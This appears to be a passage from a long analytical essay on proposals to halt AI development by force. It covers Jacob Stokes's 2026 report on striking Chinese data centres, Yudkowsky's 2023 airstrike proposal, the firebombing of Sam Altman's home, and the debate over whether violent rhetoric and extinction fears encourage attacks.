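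Even then, an attack in the Gulf would be weak evidence of how an attack on the United States or China would go. Vogt and Kollars expect both countries to keep most of their data centres at home, which protects them from “all but the most aggressive strategic attacks”. A coalition would have to carry out attacks of that kind if either country refused to halt AI development.

### What Jacob Stokes recommended

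On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the report *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes asks how AGI would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists.

The executive summary is cautious, although the report soon became known for its discussion of bombing. Stokes thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but might never matter as much to Chinese developers as to Silicon Valley. He also argues that building it would not automatically let either country dominate the other. The country that built it first would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. He lists a large-scale loss of control over AI as one of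 five ways AGI could change the balance of power.

Among other things, Stokes recommends that American policymakers set up diplomatic channels on AI with China, find ways to track progress towards AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends an exercise to explore when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from building AGI. Neither the executive summary nor the introduction mentions military strikes, and neither does CNAS's promotion of the report in its newsletter, *Sharper* (2026).

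The stronger language appeared in the press a week later, after Stokes spoke at an online event on 3 September. He said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, places his discussion of strikes on Chinese data centres at this event, while other outlets attribute it to the report. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, treats the line “Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions” as something Stokes wrote.

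Wilkins also quotes Stokes as warning that bombing “would cross a major threshold” in relations between the two countries. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on a French technology site, quotes the report as calling bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. By contrast, Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

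Many headlines left out these distinctions. The German site WinFuture called the idea crazy and described it as a proposal that the United States bomb China's AGI data centres (WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026)). The OECD's database of AI incidents has an AI-generated entry headed *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*. But CNAS (2025) takes no institutional positions, and its reports give only their authors' views. Stokes wanted the government to examine strikes as an option. That is still a serious step, because identifying possible targets and rehearsing the decision make an attack easier to order, even if the exercise persuades some officials that an attack would be a disaster.

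### The Chinese response

Chinese state media condemned the report and equated armed attacks on civilian infrastructure with terrorism, according to WinFuture. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run newspaper Global Times, gave the most detailed reply, stressing that he was writing as a private citizen. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, Hu (2026) argued that China should treat an American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He wrote that China should first retaliate against American military bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, and also hit targets in the United States, using conventional warheads.

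Hu took Stokes seriously because Stokes had worked in government and might return to it. Hu also used the report to repeat an old demand that China build more nuclear weapons, and wanted it to pass 1,000 usable warheads as soon as possible. He said he didn't want war, and that a firmer attitude from China would make it less likely.

Yudkowsky used similar reasoning in 2023 to argue that a coalition should announce its strike policy in advance. If both sides follow this advice, the coalition promises to attack and its target promises to retaliate. Each may expect the other to give way, and neither can easily back down from a public promise. Hu doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but his article shows how a nuclear power might answer an ultimatum without giving in or immediately using nuclear weapons.

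Some American experts also objected. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centres over how China might use them in future would be extremely reckless, and warned of a war between two nuclear powers. His objection applies to preventive attacks generally, including strikes to enforce a halt, though Yudkowsky would reply that waiting for proof could be fatal.

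### How the reception differed from 2023

Both Yudkowsky and Stokes discussed conventional attacks on data centres before the feared AI existed, but they had different reasons:

| | Yudkowsky, 2023 | Stokes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | AI researcher outside government | Former national security official |
| Target | A forbidden data centre in any country | Chinese data centres used for AGI |
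| Purpose | To stop everyone from building superintelligence | To stop China from getting AGI first |
| American AI development | Would stop | Would continue |
| Request to governments | Be willing to strike | Study when and how to intervene |

The press ridiculed both men. Wilkins sarcastically called Stokes's idea brilliant, and reporters at the White House had laughed in 2023 at the forecast that everyone would die. People in 2023 mostly found the forecast itself absurd, whereas most of the criticism in 2026 was about the danger of war with China, and few of the critics needed to consider whether AI might kill everyone.

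Coverage also made each proposal sound more extreme than it was. Vice had reported Yudkowsky's proposed airstrike as a nuclear threat. Coverage of Stokes got the weapon right but often said he wanted officials to carry out an option that he only wanted them to study.

His profession probably made it easier for him to discuss force as a practical matter. A commenter on *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post about the deterrence theory MAIM, had noticed that national security officials had already said some cyberattacks could justify a physical response, while people in AI policy seemed to rule out such measures without thinking about them.

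The White House exchange of 2023 had no counterpart in September 2026. Hu said that American officials had not publicly discussed a showdown of this kind. Even 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language commentary that condemned the report for poisoning the atmosphere, accepted that a think tank does not decide American policy. The two governments were then preparing for talks on AI and announced a dialogue later that month. The controversy didn't prevent diplomacy, though it may have made Chinese officials more suspicious of American motives.

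For someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, the most important difference is that American development would continue under Stokes's approach. Suppose superintelligence would cause a catastrophe with 95% probability whoever built it, and that the United States has an 80% chance of building it and China an independent 50% chance. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. A strike that completely ended China's programme would reduce that by only 9.5 percentage points, to 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%.

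If the United States had already halted, the same strike would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 47.5% to zero. The benefit would be five times as large, even with the same estimate of how deadly superintelligence is. If the strike had a one-in-five chance of causing a nuclear war half as bad as extinction, it would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points to be worthwhile. It would fall just short of that threshold if American companies were still working, and far exceed it if they had stopped. No real strike on China could be so effective, and China would be more likely to accept a halt if the United States had stopped first.

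## 2023 to 2026: how the episode affected the standing of halt advocates

By the time Jacob Stokes raised strikes on Chinese data centres in 2026, opponents of AI regulation had spent three years citing Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes to discredit other people, many of whom had never proposed military force. There is little evidence on whether the association harmed them, although Yudkowsky's critics and defenders both speak confidently about it.

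### How one sentence came to stand for a position

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed a distinction from US Prohibition between "Baptists", who sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, and "bootleggers", who stood to profit from a ban. Andreessen wrote that the Baptists in the AI debate wanted restrictions ranging from a ban on development to airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war. He considered their belief in AI doom unscientific because they offered no test that could prove it wrong, and he thought their calls for violence were a reason to question their motives too.

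Andreessen was referring to a real proposal, although Yudkowsky had asked governments to accept some risk of nuclear war, not to start one. But Andreessen's essay grouped Yudkowsky with people who wanted safety tests, licences for large models or a six-month pause. Grouping them together can make a licence look like the first step towards an airstrike.

Even sympathisers remember the TIME article mainly for its line about an airstrike. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, an episode of his podcast Doom Debates, Shapira says people recall little of the article beyond that line. He also remembers Andreessen and others tweeting in 2023 that it called for violence.

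Yudkowsky complains in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that opponents quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters", two words he did not use. He thought his actual wording made it clear that a government would be acting to protect a ban that already worked. He contrasts this with a man who attacks one data centre in his own country while all the others keep running. When he objects, people tell him that he pretty much said it, and he replies that the difference must be important if it is worth lying about.

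"Bombing data centres" is a fair description of the last step in Yudkowsky's plan, an airstrike, though nobody should present the phrase as a quotation. It is misleading as a summary of the whole plan because it omits who would attack and under what conditions. Someone who hears only that phrase can't tell whether he is proposing treaty enforcement or terrorism. Quoting him accurately would not remove every objection, however. The sentence before the famous one about an airstrike concerns a country outside the agreement, and many of his more careful critics object most to that part.

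### Advocates who kept their distance

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

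The statement did not mention a pause, a compute cap or enforcement, so people could agree about the danger without endorsing a particular remedy, and even those building the technology could sign. This made it much harder to dismiss fear of extinction as the belief of a fringe that wanted airstrikes. But it gave politicians no guidance on what to do. Yudkowsky now cites the statement as proof that the fear is respectable. He thinks most signatories came to the issue late and have not grasped all the reasons to worry, but that what they did accept is enough to justify a policy.

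Signing the statement showed only that a person took the risk seriously, not that they rejected force in general. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the statement, later co-wrote the 2025 paper on MAIM, which relies on threats of sabotage.

Activist groups set limits on their own members' conduct. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international agreement to pause development of the most powerful AI, rejects all violence, intimidation and harassment. Stop AI, a separate group, bans talk of violence from its online forum. CNN reported that Stop AI had removed its co-founders after they made “provocative statements”.

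Such rules don't settle what governments should do. An activist can refuse to harm anyone and still campaign for a treaty ultimately enforced by military force, just as a pacifist may want the police to arrest burglars. The two positions are consistent but hard to explain in a headline, and the activists suddenly had to explain them in April 2026.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. Less than two hours later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Security staff said he had told them he came to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. *Criminal Complaint*, which FBI agent Villalobos (2026) submitted to a federal court three days later, gives this account and alleges that Moreno-Gama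 was responsible for both incidents.

Police found a document on him that Villalobos believes he wrote. In it he said he had killed or tried to kill Altman. He listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, and wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he “must lead by example”. Another part was about the danger of AI and “our impending extinction”. The document ended with a letter telling Altman that if he lived, he should take his survival as a divine sign to redeem himself.

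If the document is genuine, fear of extinction was at least part of the motive. The agent's summary does not mention airstrikes, a treaty or Yudkowsky. But she was writing to show grounds for an arrest and left out much of what investigators knew, so little can be concluded from their absence.

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. Craig Missakian, the U.S. Attorney for the Northern District of California, said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). California brought separate charges, including attempted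 arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged*, 2026).

He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, attributed his actions to a mental health crisis and said he had been advocating peaceful measures against the danger of AI (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). She also accused prosecutors of inflating a vandalism case to win a billionaire's support (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). In June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack, and were considering whether he had an accomplice (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

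At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces ordinary prosecution with treatment. Ward said the defence was not seeking diversion for now. She said he had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

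Moreno-Gama had some contact with both activist groups. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had joined the group's public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Anyone can join the server, and PauseAI said he was never a formal member. Fortune (2026) quoted a message from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of his messages explicitly called for violence. He used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*.

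Stop AI reported that earlier in 2026 he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting when told it would. Both groups have an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him, but their accounts are specific enough for investigators to check against the messages. By these accounts, he found no support for violence among people who shared his fear, though the forum's rules could not restrain him once he left.

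Halt advocates quickly condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. PauseAI said that everyone deserved to be safe, including Altman and his family. The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, called the attack “despicable and utterly indefensible” in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Some people in Silicon Valley nevertheless accused critics of AI of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Shapira recalls that Andreessen and others treated the suspect's presence on PauseAI's server as conclusive evidence.

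The episode created an immediate practical problem for halt advocates. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, was travelling to Washington that week for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She told Fortune that when she landed, she was answering questions about somebody who had attacked Altman's house.

### Whether talk of airstrikes encouraged it

A few days later Shapira invited anyone who thought people like him had called for violence to debate him. John Alioto, an independent AI engineer who has worked with Microsoft and Google, accepted. Alioto argued that Yudkowsky's language about airstrikes, combined with the confidence that everyone would otherwise die, was violent rhetoric that could affect how other people behaved. He did not blame Shapira or Yudkowsky for the crime, and said it made no sense to hold people responsible for something they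 had no part in.

Alioto's best point was that people who expect doom are inconsistent. He said they are willing to follow a long chain of events from today's AI to human extinction, yet struggle to follow a much shorter one from talk of airstrikes to somebody else's violence. He added that the TIME article made no exception for allies, people who work in data centres or countries that had never joined the treaty, and asked whether the coalition would bomb a data centre underneath the Kremlin.

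Shapira, who puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at around 50%, agreed that an airstrike is violence. But he compared the policy to a tree of possibilities in which most branches end peacefully and one ends in an airstrike because somebody has broken the treaty. He argued that it was misleading to describe the whole tree as a call for violence because of that branch, since any proposal for a strictly enforced rule has a similar branch.

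Shapira described the target as a violator of a treaty that countries had adopted by a democratic vote. Alioto replied that Shapira had misstated Yudkowsky's position, and Alioto was right, because the proposal in the TIME article also covers countries outside the agreement. Including those countries is a serious objection to the proposal as international policy, but the article is still an appeal to governments and not encouragement for an individual to attack a house.

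Shapira asked whether Alioto would support the treaty if he came to believe in the danger. Alioto said no, because he was not an expert on military intervention and thought violent rhetoric was unhelpful. He said that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had made it impossible for people to credit him with any good idea by sending letter bombs. He preferred the example of Carl Sagan, the astronomer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, to that of the Weather Underground, a radical group that bombed the US Capitol. Alioto estimated that the world had 60,000 to 80,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s and has 10,000 to 12,000 now.

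The end of the Cold War contributed much more to that decline than any campaigner did. The example also supports Alioto's advice better than his accusation. Sagan warned in the 1980s that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter", and he discussed the possible extinction of humanity. A person can evidently make a terrifying forecast and still campaign peacefully. Yudkowsky differs from Sagan in endorsing an airstrike, so Alioto's case has to rest on that rather than on the talk of doom.

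They also discussed whether Yudkowsky should have written "strong deterrent" instead of "airstrike", which would have given opponents less to quote. Yudkowsky answers in his essay that if he had left enforcement vague, the same people would have said he didn't realise that somebody might have to enforce his pretty treaty. He also thinks countries must know in advance what the coalition would do. That is a good reason for diplomats to be blunt with a government that is building a forbidden cluster, but a weaker reason for bluntness in a 2023 magazine article, written before any coalition or treaty existed.

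Nothing in the public record shows that the talk of airstrikes influenced the suspect. There is better evidence that fears of extinction did, since they appear in the document. The suspect could have been psychotic, as the defence says, and still have been influenced by those fears, because people in psychosis often build their delusions from ideas around them. Even if the fears did influence the suspect, that would not make other people who hold them responsible for the attack.

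Some critics make a statistical version of the charge, which they call stochastic terrorism. If a message raises each reader's chance of committing an attack by one in ten million, an audience of ten million produces one additional attack on average, even though nobody can predict who will carry it out. The arithmetic is correct, but the one-in-ten-million figure is invented and nobody knows the real one. The same calculation would also apply to alarming statements about climate change, abortion or war, including true ones. The argument gives speakers a reason to choose their words carefully and reject individual violence plainly, but it can't show that they should keep quiet.

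Yudkowsky argues that silence would be more dangerous than criticising AI. Leaders of a movement should ask their followers to behave, he says, but mental illness is too common for them to succeed every time. He points to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, which had found critical security flaws in every major operating system and browser. If AI is already capable of harm on that scale, he argues, society can't forbid criticism of it because of how one disturbed person might react.

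Altman's response was more moderate than some of his defenders'. According to eWeek, he accepted that the fear of AI was justified but rejected violence.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks only law could work

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published after the attack, Yudkowsky still accepts that law rests on force, but stresses that people can predict lawful force and avoid it. They can avoid being shot by the state by, for example, paying their taxes, but they can't plan around a stranger with a firebomb.

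He then argues that a law should apply as widely as the harm it is meant to prevent. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would generally leave the matter to them and the company. If it also harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities or countries can set their own rules. A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he thinks only a worldwide rule can protect anyone.

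An attack on one person or company cannot create such a rule. Yudkowsky writes that if Demis Hassabis decided to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and that if Google's founders shut down all its AI research, the researchers would join other companies. He asks whether anyone who read a headline about his own arrest for attacking an AI company would conclude that superintelligence would never arrive.

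He contrasts this with campaigns in which partial success helps. Activists who stop one coal-fired power station, for example, keep a little carbon dioxide out of the air.

This is a convincing account of an industry with many well-funded competitors, and it answers people who say that anyone who truly expected extinction would already be violent. Yudkowsky says some of them also wrongly conclude that the belief in extinction must be false because it might lead somebody to violence. The dangers of a technology don't depend on how people might react to hearing about them. He points out that many people after 1945 expected nuclear weapons to spread until somebody used them, and that they worked on agreements to limit the weapons rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines.

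One reader questioned the essay's comparison between violence and killing puppies to cure a child's cancer. Nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, whereas an attacker may see Altman as one of the people driving the AI race. The comparison therefore doesn't address the attacker's mistake, which is to assume that removing someone who contributes to a problem would solve it. The essay's section on replaceable executives addresses that mistake much better.

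Yudkowsky also addresses young people who see themselves as humanity's defenders. Some accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, had taunted people like them before and after the attack for not being violent. He tells them that their opponents do this because violence would help the accelerationist side. He argues that society is right to penalise movements that seem to gain from violence, since otherwise their leaders could send out assassins and then disown them. But penalising a whole movement whenever one person attacks somebody gives its opponents a reason to provoke an attack.

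### States that don't follow their own rules

Readers of the essay questioned its division between lawful states and lawless individuals. One agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but saw no argument that states provide it. This reader wrote that in the English Civil War, Parliament's use of force against Charles I drew its legitimacy from rules the king was violating, not from Parliament's place in the state. Governments that escape accountability often punish people arbitrarily, whatever their laws are.

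Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this by describing "a high-functioning ideal state" and adding that not all countries are like that. But his proposal depends on a coalition of real states, including the United States and China, that would use force beyond its members' borders, where no court could reliably restrain them. MIRI's treaty drafts make the rule predictable by setting a numerical compute cap, but enforcement is much less predictable because any signatory may decide for itself whether the evidence is credible. A country that stayed below the cap could still be attacked if a rival misread its electricity use.

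Another reader asked what people should do when legal remedies fail because rich companies have captured the law. Others brought up the American revolutionaries, who took up arms against their government and won. A common reply was that political violence can be defensible only where people have no other way to change their government. Critics of AI companies in the United States can vote, sue, publish and lobby. They may think these methods are too slow, but PauseAI's meetings in Congress show that the methods are available.

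### "It would not work" and "it is wrong"

Much of the essay argues that unlawful violence would fail. Several readers found this an uncomfortable basis for condemning attempted murder. Some asked whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it could stop AI. Yudkowsky replied that he had not said so, and referred them to his older essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*.

He emphasised that attacks don't work so that his argument would also reach people who have no moral objections to violence. As he puts it, “Even if you offer your soul to the Devil, the Devil is not buying.” In his view, good people already have such objections, but the people most in need of persuasion may have abandoned theirs.

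Arguing that such attacks fail because executives can be replaced is a sensible tactic, but it doesn't fully explain what is wrong with the attacks, because it depends on facts about the industry that could change. If a single company held an irreplaceable secret, the argument would no longer apply, but the objection to killing its staff would be as strong as before. Someone who rejects violence only because it fails also has to keep reassessing whether it would work, and a frightened or unwell person is likely to judge that badly. Other people in AI safety said plainly that the attack was evil, but doubted that saying so would persuade anyone who was considering another.

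The older essay offers a better foundation. It argues that humans evolved to find noble reasons for seizing power and breaking rules, and that we can't see this bias in ourselves. Someone who concludes that a normally terrible act would serve the greater good should therefore distrust the conclusion and follow the rule. This advice doesn't depend on how many AI companies there are or how sure a person is of doom.

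However, a president who becomes convinced that bombing another country would save humanity has the same kind of mind as a private citizen with a similar conviction, and far more power. Yudkowsky can answer that legislatures, treaties and public warnings exist to check that kind of reasoning before anyone acts on it. That answer depends on how well the checks work, so it fits a strike that many governments have debated and approved better than one that a single alarmed government orders on its own evidence.

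### Research on violent protest

Yudkowsky says statistics show that non-violent movements achieve their aims more often, especially in countries with working police forces. The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. These were mass campaigns to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede, so they are weak evidence about campaigns to regulate an industry. The violent campaigns may also have faced more brutal opponents, which would have lowered their success rate whatever methods they chose.

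Experiments avoid that problem because researchers decide who reads about which kind of protest. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined the results of studies in which people read news articles about violent or non-violent protests and then rated the protesters' cause. Some of the articles were real and some were invented. Non-violent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, a modest effect that would move an average reader ahead of about 60% of the others. Violent protest lowered support by 0.04 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.12.

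The experiments therefore give good evidence that peaceful protest helps a cause, but they don't show whether violence harms it, has no effect or helps slightly. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed this literature was 80% confident that violent protest doesn't work but only 40% confident that it backfires. Yudkowsky may well be right that futile violence has harmed his cause, but these results don't establish it.

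Another reader thought the research might be biased, because violent groups that win can intimidate people into not calling them violent, and few academics want to publish a paper showing that violence works. This reader also pointed out that former members of the Weather Underground now hold university posts. Others replied that the relevant question is whether the bombings advanced the group's cause, and that the bombers' later careers are not evidence either way.

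An extreme faction can also help moderates by making them look reasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found this effect in online experiments about animal rights and climate activism. This result complicates the common assumption that Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes must have hurt everyone with similar views. A six-month pause may have looked more moderate after he demanded an indefinite halt with military enforcement. But the effect depends on the audience distinguishing moderates from the extreme faction, and Andreessen's essay encouraged readers to treat them as one group.

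None of these studies tested anything quite like the TIME article. Yudkowsky was proposing that governments use force under a future agreement, not protesting violently, and voters regularly support such proposals when they concern drug cartels or nuclear weapons.

### Polls and politicians

Public opinion did not turn against slowing AI in the months after the article. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute in the autumn of 2025, roughly two-thirds of American adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was shown to be safe and controllable. About one in twenty wanted development to continue as fast as possible without regulation.

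Both sponsors favour stronger regulation, and their questions may have influenced the answers. The polls also asked about different things, so they don't show a trend. More importantly, respondents could support a slower pace without giving anything up. They may never have heard of Yudkowsky, and may have been thinking about jobs, fake videos or electricity bills. A question about bombing a foreign data centre would be a much better test of support for his proposal. None of the polls measured the effect of the article itself, which would have required asking similar people about halt advocates with and without showing it to them.

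Politicians' behaviour is slightly more informative, because they have reputations to protect. In March 2023 people in the White House press room laughed at the forecast of extinction. By 2025, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, members of Congress were asking them for proposals. If writing about airstrikes in TIME had ruined Yudkowsky's reputation, elected politicians would presumably have avoided him. But this account comes from Yudkowsky and Soares themselves, and asking to see a proposal is far from supporting it. AI had also become much more capable in the meantime, which could have made politicians listen regardless of what he had written.

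Yudkowsky describes one case in which his advice may have changed a bill. The sponsors of a proposed American ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, and he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country. They later added a provision against exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that his words might have had any effect, and doesn't claim to know that they did. Limits on chip exports were part of his 2023 programme, but had attracted far less attention than the airstrike proposal, and customs officers can enforce them.
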